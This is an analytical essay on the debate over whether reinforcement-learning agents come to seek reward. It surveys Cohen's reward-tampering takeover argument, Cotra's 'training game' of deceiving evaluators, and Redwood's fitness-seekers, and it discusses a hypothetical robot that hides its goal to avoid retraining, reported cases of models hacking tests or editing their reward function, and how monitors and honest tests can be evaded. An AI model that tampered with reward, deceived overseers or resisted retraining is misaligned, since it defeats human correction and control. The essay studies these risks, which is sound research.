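Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take control of its reward signal. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards could equal the number on the box or the number the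 camera sees, and both explanations fit all the data so far. If the agent puts a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, it finds that its reward depends on what the camera sees. The best way to get reward from then on is to control what the camera sees and make sure that nobody can ever interfere.

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022):

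1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the camera.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
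6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

Given the last two assumptions, the agent's interest in the camera would be catastrophic. The agent would use all the energy it could get to protect its reward, and it would defeat people who wanted some of that energy to grow food.

None of the six states outright that the agent tries to get reward. Cohen thinks the first implies it, and later regretted not making this clear. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what earns points, and then do it. He concludes that an agent can't be extremely good at getting reward in general without trying to get it.

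| Reading | Where it conflicts with the argument |
|---|---|
| Definitional | With none of the six assumptions, but it shows that the desire for reward needs separate support |
| Training-signal | With the set-up, in which the agent treats reward as information about its goal |
| Non-optimality | With assumption 2, if acting rationally means acting optimally |
| Not-the-main-goal | With nothing, if the agent wants reward as a means |
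| Unlikely-to-be-learned | With assumption 1 as Cohen understands it, and with assumption 3 in his vocabulary |

The training-signal reading is a good objection for a policy that never receives its reward as an input. It is weaker for the recurrent network that reads its past rewards, and it does not apply to an agent built to plan for predicted reward. The non-optimality reading makes little difference, because an agent could discover the camera's role and act on it without planning perfectly.

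One commenter illustrated the gap in the first assumption with a monk who works out that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen replied that an agent's deeper reasons don't matter. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, anyone could predict his arrest without knowing his motive. This reply applies to the approval robot, which pursues its score for the sake of something else, but not to the monk, who isn't pursuing narcotics at all.

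Cohen describes agents like the monk differently. Where other people would say that a program just wants to win at chess, he says it believes that reward comes from winning at chess, and he regards the two statements as equivalent. In his terms, a floor robot has an enormous bias towards the hypothesis that reward comes from binned trash, which would violate the third assumption. Cohen accepts that a program that knows only chess could have this kind of bias, since it would need a much more complicated theory to suspect that a computer somewhere was recording its wins. He thinks the bias is much less likely in agents that have to understand the real world anyway.

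However, a belief should respond to evidence in a way that a goal need not. Suppose the trash robot starts out a billion times more confident that reward comes from binned trash than that it comes from the button. Then someone presses the button several times while the bin is empty, and each press brings reward. If that result is 1,000 times as likely under the button hypothesis, three presses bring the odds to even, and a fourth makes them 1,000 to 1 in favour of the button. A robot that wanted reward would now go for the button. A floor robot would draw the same conclusion about where reward comes from but go on cleaning. Its goal easily explains its indifference to the button, which would be a very strange bias if it were part of a belief.

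Cohen estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more, assuming that someone develops human-level AI by 2070. He got this figure by adding up the chances of several routes to survival, which came to 61%. He gave a 10% chance to one route, in which every dangerous agent that careless developers build violates at least one assumption. Someone who accepted the unlikely-to-be-learned reading would raise that 10%, perhaps by a lot.

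But if a single agent that seeks reward in this way is enough for Cohen's scenario, a low probability for each agent gives little reassurance. Suppose each training run has a 2% chance of producing such an agent, and developers carry out 100 independent runs. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. So even the strongest reading could be true of nearly every agent without making Cohen's scenario improbable.

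### Does the danger depend on reward?

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra describes a company that trains one powerful model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks with human feedback. She expects Alex to play the "training game", doing whatever scores well and deceiving its evaluators when that raises its score, and she expects this kind of training to end in an AI takeover unless developers take special precautions. Ngo asked Turner whether his essay disagreed with anything specific in Cotra's account. Turner had decided not to list any disagreements, and Shah said only that he disagreed with her account somewhat, for similar reasons. The definitional reading doesn't contradict Cotra, because she argues for her conclusion from how Alex's training would work. The not-the-main-goal reading doesn't contradict her either, because in the *Appendices* on the blog Cold Takes she leaves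 open whether Alex cares about short-term reward or about something longer-term. Only the unlikely-to-be-learned reading contradicts her, since Alex has to pursue high scores for some reason. She also describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers could show that a model recognizes red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. She would want to see many such predictions succeed.

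Vladimir Nesov pointed out that a policy must have some goal for worries about deception to apply, but the goal needn't be reward. For example, a robot that wants to hoard shiny objects might bin trash perfectly until its owners ship it, because it expects them to retrain it if they discover its goal. The not-the-main-goal reading is true of this robot, yet the robot still deceives its owners. Only the unlikely-to-be-learned reading would make this kind of deception unlikely, because the robot seeks reward as a means throughout its training, but the o3 results count against that reading most.

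### "True" and "weak" reward optimizers

After Turner distinguished tampering from specification gaming in 2025, some of his readers discussed whether the difference matters in practice. They called a reward optimizer "true" if it would overwrite its own reward if it could, and "weak" if it does whatever the untampered reward function would score highly.

One reader didn't see why developers should plan differently for the two, except in the rare cases where an AI can access the reward value stored in the computer's memory. After deployment there would presumably be no reward to overwrite. A true reward optimizer might then become confused and misbehave obviously, which could even be helpful.

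Another reader thought the difference mattered a lot. Developers who were confident that they had a true optimizer would know its goal, so they could worry less about unexpected goals and more about securing the reward process. This reader also expected the first human-level AIs to still receive reward after release through continual learning, in which developers keep training a model while people use it. The first reader agreed about continual learning but doubted that an AI would come to pursue the reward number itself unless it had come across a chance to tamper with it during training. Such chances would be very hard to stumble on in a professional training system.

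That doubt is reasonable, but Anthropic's model did occasionally edit its reward function without ever having earned reward for doing so.

In the trash robot example, both kinds of optimizer will hide trash behind the bin if the camera can't see it there, so a better camera helps with both. Only the true optimizer will tape down the button, so locking the button helps only with that kind. If the lock holds, the true optimizer can do no better than the weak one, and the two behave alike. Developers who don't know which kind they have should therefore lock the button and keep improving the camera.

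### Goals that are close to reward

*Fitness-Seekers*, the January 2026 essay from Redwood Research, places both kinds of optimizer in the first of Mallen's three families. This family consists of reward-seekers and their close relatives, and the essay calls them all fitness-seekers. It considers several of the relatives about as plausible as reward-seekers because they also have simple goals that work across all of training.

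An agent might instead care only about the reward that follows its present action. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode, in which case it would behave the same as an agent that wants reward for the whole episode. This goal might still be safer, because an agent could hardly take over the world in one action.

For an agent that cares about the whole episode, the danger depends on how long it thinks the episode is. If its reward arrives as soon as it finishes a small task, it has no time to disempower anyone. If it regards its entire deployment as one episode, a takeover could be the surest way to a high score. Continual learning also matters because it could give a model grounds for regarding its deployment this way.

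Redwood Research is less sure than Turner's readers about what a reward-seeker would do when no reward is present. The reward-seeker might keep acting as though it were in training, however strong the evidence to the contrary, because an agent that stopped doing so whenever it thought training was over would sometimes be wrong and lose reward. Or its other motives might determine its behavior, for better or worse.

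Reward-seekers are in some ways easier to manage than other misaligned agents. If developers use one copy of a model to monitor another, a copy that cares only about its own reward gains nothing by covering for the other, at least while the developers can still recognize misbehaviour when they look closely. Developers can also truthfully tell a model that it controls its own training inside a sealed system, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. This test works like the credible offer of reward that a strict reward-seeker would accept, although a reward-seeker may not believe the developers.

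An influence-seeker wants to be the model used after training and will give up reward for that, so it would behave well in the honest test. Developers who keep training away the reward-seekers they catch may therefore end up with influence-seekers, or with reward-seekers that no longer trust the test. They could stop and look for a better method, but a company racing its competitors may not want to lose the time.

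A later essay, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), finds that the misalignment of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. It calls for substantial concern, though it considers fitness-seekers safer in many ways than schemers with long-term plans. An influence-seeker doesn't want reward for its own sake, so it is consistent with the reading that reward is not the main goal. Developers who checked only whether reward was their model's main goal would correctly conclude that it wasn't, but could still deploy an agent that would take power once it was sure of keeping it.

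## Where did the two sides talk past each other?

Turner and his critics often used the same words for different things. Some of their disputes disappear once each word has a fixed meaning, but a few are real.

### Whose optimization target?

Ngo disliked the title of *Reward is not the optimization target* because it implies there is only one optimization target. He distinguishes the training algorithm's target from the policy's target, and avoids talking about the agent's target because "agent" can mean either the algorithm or the policy. In these terms, reward can be the target of REINFORCE, because its average update raises expected reward, even if the trash robot it trains pursues something else.

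Daniel Filan defended one of the quotations in Turner's appendix on similar grounds. He wrote that finding a policy that earns a lot of reward is the agent's job, in the sense that developers would look for another training algorithm if theirs didn't find one. He expected trained agents to come close to maximizing reward in situations that training easily reaches, but not in situations it doesn't easily reach, such as a world with a valid Bitcoin blockchain of 20 million blocks (the real one had about 749,000 at the time). This claim is about how much reward agents earn, so Turner could accept it without changing his mind about what they want.

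The same distinction helps explain Turner's disagreement with the commenter who insisted that anything that doesn't optimize reward is not a reinforcement learning agent. The commenter argued that people program such agents to optimize reward, and that the agents do it by changing their behaviour over many trials. Turner answered with the policy-gradient formula, which makes rewarded actions more likely but contains no instruction to the agent to optimize reward. Both descriptions are accurate, but an agent that changes its behaviour over many trials has to include the training algorithm, and Turner was talking about the policy. The commenter's definition therefore implies that the trash robot is no longer a reinforcement learning agent once the engineers unplug the button and ship it.

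Ngo predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers if Turner asked them about the two targets separately, provided they accepted that a policy can have a target. Turner's partial retraction over *Reward is Enough* fits this prediction, since the paper's summary makes sense as a claim about the algorithm.

Turner also resists the half of the distinction that concerns the algorithm. In a later comment, he called it a mistake to say that the point of reinforcement learning is to select for high reward. When a colleague described the field as finding optimal policies, Turner replied that it is about learning from reinforcement, and that the focus on optimal policies is left over from when problems were small enough to solve with a table. He also quoted *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a paper on testing agents in video games, which notes that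 some agents can maximize their score by repeating a loop of small rewards. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as progress, but a poor reason to deny that training selects for high scores, because the loop is a high-scoring strategy that training found.

A LessWrong essay from December 2025 distinguishes an agent's target states, the situations it acts to bring about, from its success metric, the quantity it uses to judge how valuable a situation is. The essay agrees with Turner that agents don't usually learn to pursue reward as such, so it doesn't count reward as a target state. But it does count reward as a success metric, and therefore as an optimization target in another sense.

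Ngo assigns one target to an algorithm and the other to a policy, whereas in the essay one agent has both. This makes little difference for a robot that has finished training, since it only acts on target states it has already learned. But a robot that keeps learning on the job has to weigh its usual way of cleaning against experiments that might turn out better, and according to the essay, it needs reward as a common measure to compare them.

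The argument shows that such a robot may need some measure, but the measure doesn't have to be reward. A floor robot could judge an experiment by how much more trash it expects to bin. A robot trained by REINFORCE can do without a measure, because it samples its actions and so sometimes tries unusual ones. Even a measure learned from reward can diverge from reward, as when the critic network in CoinRun assigned value to the wall and ignored the coin. The essay comes close to accepting this in a note, which describes reward signals as evidence of value, as depth perception is evidence of distance.

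### Cheese, dopamine and numbers

Filan and Turner also disagreed about a sentence from *Reinforcement learning: The Good, The Bad and The Ugly*, a neuroscience paper that the appendix quotes as an example of the mistake. According to the sentence, animals learn to choose actions that obtain rewards, and one goal they might have is to optimize the expected sum of future rewards. Filan thought this was correct on its plainest reading. He took "rewards" to mean things like tasty food and mating, which animals value and can trade off against each other. He said the sentence would be false if animals had very unstable rewards or couldn't make consistent trade-offs.

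Turner said he would retract his complaint if the paper used "reward" in this way, but he doubted that it did. The paper gives finding cheese as an example of an outcome that matters to an animal, but finding cheese isn't a number that one can add up. He thought the paper was discounting and summing something more like dopamine, or the brain's reward prediction error (the difference between expected and actual reward). Filan replied that dopamine is a chemical, so one can't add that up either. On his reading, the paper uses "reward" for a number that represents how good the cheese is, and sometimes for the cheese as well. He compared this to physicists using the same name for a velocity and the function that computes it.

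Filan seems to be right about the sentence, which goes on to describe obtaining rewards as a case of achieving goals. That description fits rewards like cheese better than rewards like dopamine. But this reading doesn't help refute Turner. If rewards are whatever an agent values, both robots optimize reward, the floor robot because it values clean floors and the signal robot because it values the number. Turner is predicting which of these robots training will produce, and Filan's sense of "reward" doesn't distinguish between them.

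The same ambiguity nearly misled Turner about his own essay. By 2025, people were using "reward hacking" to describe language models hardcoding the answers to tests, and he drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had been wrong. Then he remembered that the essay was not about such behaviour. He thinks nobody would have taken the behaviour as evidence against him if it had usually been called "specification gaming".

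Olli Järviniemi cites a Claude model that hacked its tests as a real example of reward-seeking. He and Turner could agree about everything the model did and still disagree about whether it sought reward. One commenter admitted to saying all the time that training makes an AI want to get reward, meaning only that the AI does what the untampered reward function would score highly. The commenter was willing to use another phrase but didn't know one that felt natural and wasn't much longer.

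### What counts as a mechanism?

Christiano and Turner disagreed about whether there was a good mechanistic story for reward-seeking, partly because they meant different things by "mechanistic". Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of error. Christiano said that if one model gets a lower loss than another, this is a "strong prima facie and mechanistic explanation" for why gradient descent would learn the first. Turner replied that by a mechanistic explanation he meant one that traces the causal chain by which something happens, and that Christiano had given a possibly good explanation of only why it should happen.

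Christiano and Turner were asking for different explanations in the example of the trash robot with 30 mistaken episodes. For Christiano, the extra reward for predicting the grader is already a mechanistic reason to expect training to find a policy that predicts the grader. Turner would want to know in which episode the robot first hid the trash and what the update then strengthened. If the robot hardly ever tries hiding trash, there may be no such episode.

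Christiano's use of the word is reasonable, since gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so the loss helps cause whatever training finds. But only the slope at the robot's present policy can affect the next update. A distant policy's low loss has no effect until training gets near that policy. Turner also pointed out that the loss can change during training. For example, a deep Q-network learns from a store of its own experiences, so its loss depends on what earlier versions of the network did.

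Turner's own account doesn't quite meet his standard. He describes updates as strengthening thoughts about trash or thoughts about reward, but concedes that gradients may not translate neatly into English and that he isn't certain his model is legitimate. His advice to other researchers is also more lenient than his standard. He tells them to use selection arguments mostly to come up with possible failures, and then to check whether each one has a plausible mechanism. Christiano had done the first step. The remaining question between them was whether real training would contain enough rewarded examples of pleasing the grader, which is a factual question that a better definition of "mechanistic" would not have answered.

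### "Won't" and "won't necessarily"

Byrnes liked the essay and basically agreed with it, but preferred "won't necessarily" to "won't" in its claim about maximizing reward. He thinks of reinforcement learning as a very general way of stating a problem, so he was reluctant to make any claim about reinforcement learning agents in general. He thought the early part of the essay seemed to make confident claims about every possible agent, while the part on the choice of algorithm seemed more careful.

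If three training runs in ten produced reward-seekers, it would be false that training won't produce them but true that it won't necessarily do so. A critic who reads the essay as making the stronger claim will reply that training might well produce reward-seekers. A defender who believed only the weaker claim can accept that reply and not see why the critic considers it an objection.

In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen argues against Turner that the thesis is not true "in any substantive sense" even for policy gradients, because a model-free algorithm may learn something that optimizes reward. He adds that a model-based algorithm may learn something that doesn't, and that the outcome depends on details such as the environment and the amount of data. This refutes an unqualified "will not" but supports Byrnes's version.

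Järviniemi had trouble with the same distinction. He retracted his favourable review, explaining in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that he had felt unsure of the algorithms' details and had been conforming to people who disagreed with Turner. He later decided that this was an overreaction and restored the review, but wished he had said more explicitly that reward might be an optimization target. He had never claimed that reward-seeking was unlikely, but he thought a casual reader could easily think he had.

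### Can a means become an end?

After Ngo objected that intelligent policies would think about reward anyway, Turner asked whether it would have been clearer to say that reward doesn't reinforce such thoughts "into terminal values". Ngo thought it would, but saw a new problem. If reward becomes an instrumental value, Turner's claim depends on the difference between instrumental and terminal values, which Ngo found fuzzy, especially in people. He therefore thought a strong instrumental value could plausibly also become a terminal one, unless very different processes produce the two.

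Williams's rule gives Ngo some support. Suppose the robot uses two inputs to decide whether to please its grader. The first is 1 when the grader would reward the action, and the second is 1 when a high score would keep the robot out of the scrapyard. Both are always 1 during training. The weights start at zero, so the robot initially pleases the grader with probability 0.5. If it does so once and receives a reward of 1, a step size of 1 raises both weights to 0.5 and the probability to 0.73. If the owners then promise never to scrap another robot, the second input drops to 0, but the probability falls only to 0.62. The robot now has a slight tendency to please the grader that no longer depends on the scrapyard.

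A real network that reasons about its goals may not work like two weights. But Turner's example of the pizza eater who drifts towards caring about reward for its own sake has the same structure as the two-weight case. Turner doesn't ask whether the person first thought about reward as an end or as a means.

Turner does answer the stronger claim that reward would become the main goal. In a footnote about the pizza, he says that the person was probably also thinking about reality, such as going into the shop, and that the update would strengthen some of those thoughts too. The trash robot's update likewise strengthened the weight for the scrapyard as much as the weight for the grader. So Ngo is right that it's plausible for reward to become a terminal value, but it needn't be the primary one. Turner also hadn't granted Ngo's premise that reward will probably become a strong instrumental value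 in general. He agreed only that intelligent policies would understand reward, and would think about it a lot if they were deceiving their developers.

### Turner and Bengio

By Turner's account, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio gave a talk at an alignment workshop in which he presented the view that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers, and he was incredulous when Turner disagreed. They talked afterwards, and Turner sent him the essay, but Bengio disagreed with that too. This worried Turner because Bengio influences AI policy, and Turner didn't want people to distrust a training method because of words like "reward" and "agent".

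A commenter suggested that Turner and Bengio had misunderstood each other. On this reading, Turner meant that the policy doesn't have to adopt the reward function as its goal, while Bengio may have meant that training searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Turner was fairly sure the commenter was wrong. He said Bengio had been talking about trained policies and had claimed they would by default maximize reward even in situations unlike their training. The next slide cited the paper by Cohen and his colleagues about agents that take control of their reward, which is about what agents will do. Turner added that Bengio later seemed to back down, but in a way that didn't fit the slides.

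The talk's transcript partly supports each of them. In *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) described an AI that might seize the keyboard people use to enter its reward and then stop them from interfering. He called this a cartoon scenario, but it only works if the trained agent wants reward, which fits Turner's interpretation. An audience member then asked how likely reinforcement learning was to produce an agent that maximizes reward. The transcript doesn't name the questioner, but the questions match Turner's account. Bengio answered, "Right now, I would say not," and added that he didn't know about the systems of the next few years.

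Up to that point, the two agreed about the systems of 2023. But the questioner then objected that Cohen's results assume a policy that already cares about reward. Bengio replied that having something to maximize is the whole point of maximizing. The questioner said, "I don't think that RL does that," and Bengio asked whether he really didn't think that reinforcement learning maximizes reward. The questioner said he didn't. Bengio said he didn't understand and suggested discussing it later.

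The subject had changed from the agents that reinforcement learning produces to reinforcement learning itself. Ngo's distinction would have helped, because someone can consistently say that the algorithm maximizes reward and that today's trained agents don't. The commenter was therefore probably right about the end of the exchange, even if Turner was right about the slides. In December 2025, Turner still cited Bengio as claiming that reinforcement learning leads to reward maximizers by definition. That is hard to reconcile with "right now, I would say not", since a definition wouldn't change in a few years.

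Better terms might not have ended the argument, though. Turner has met people who accept in general that a policy can learn the wrong goal but forget this elsewhere in their reasoning. When he points out the mistake, they cite their general belief as proof that they don't make it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, makes the case for worrying about tampering more carefully. The theory of reinforcement learning assumes that whatever provides the reward lies outside the agent's environment, so the agent can only get more reward by changing its environment in ways that earn it. But when developers train a general-purpose agent, the computer that stores the rewards is part of that environment. This correctly explains how an agent could have the opportunity to tamper, but it doesn't show that the agent would want to, because a floor robot with access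 to the same computer would have no reason to change the stored rewards.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also cites the Anthropic experiment in which a model occasionally edited its reward function as evidence that leading AIs are capable of weak forms of tampering. Turner cites the same experiment as evidence that such AIs aren't inclined to tamper. Both claims can be true, since the model made the edit in far fewer than 1% of trials.

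### Who disagrees about what?

The table below uses the same definitions for everyone. "Already known" means the person accepted a reading but denied that it was new.

Christiano didn't directly discuss the definition of reinforcement learning, but he said that his selection argument isn't a theorem, which implies that reward is not a policy's goal by definition. He also expected training to find policies that choose actions for their expected reward. Such a policy could be a signal robot or an approval robot, so he left open whether reward would be its terminal goal. Ngo called a terminal goal of reward plausible, which is weaker than predicting that it will be usual. Byrnes found it hard to predict whether an agent would come to want reward, task completion, or both.

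Nobody in the table clearly affirms that training is unlikely to produce reward-seeking to any important degree. Turner's boldest sentences suggest this claim, and four of the critics deny it. The clearest real disagreement is over whether reward will be the main goal of capable agents. Branwen and Herd expect it to be for agents that are smart enough and plan with a model, while Turner expects his main lessons to hold for those agents too.

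| Person | Definitional | Training-signal | Non-optimality | Not the main goal | Unlikely to be learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2022 | Affirms | Affirms | Affirms | Affirms | No stated view |
| Turner, 2025 | Affirms | Affirms | No stated view | Affirms | No stated view |
| Van Merwijk and Hubinger | Already known | Already known for the policy's goals; van Merwijk denies the rest | No stated view | No stated view | No stated view |
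| Ngo | Already known | Already known for the policy's goals | Affirms | No stated view | Denies |
| Christiano | Affirms | No stated view | Already known | No stated view | Denies |
| Byrnes | Affirms | No stated view | Affirms | No stated view | No stated view |
| Branwen | Affirms | No stated view | No stated view | Denies | Denies |
| Herd | Affirms | No stated view | Affirms for people | Denies | Denies |
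| **Does a disagreement survive fixed terms?** | No | Only over whether reward can record what designers want | No | Yes | Only over how much reward-seeking to expect |
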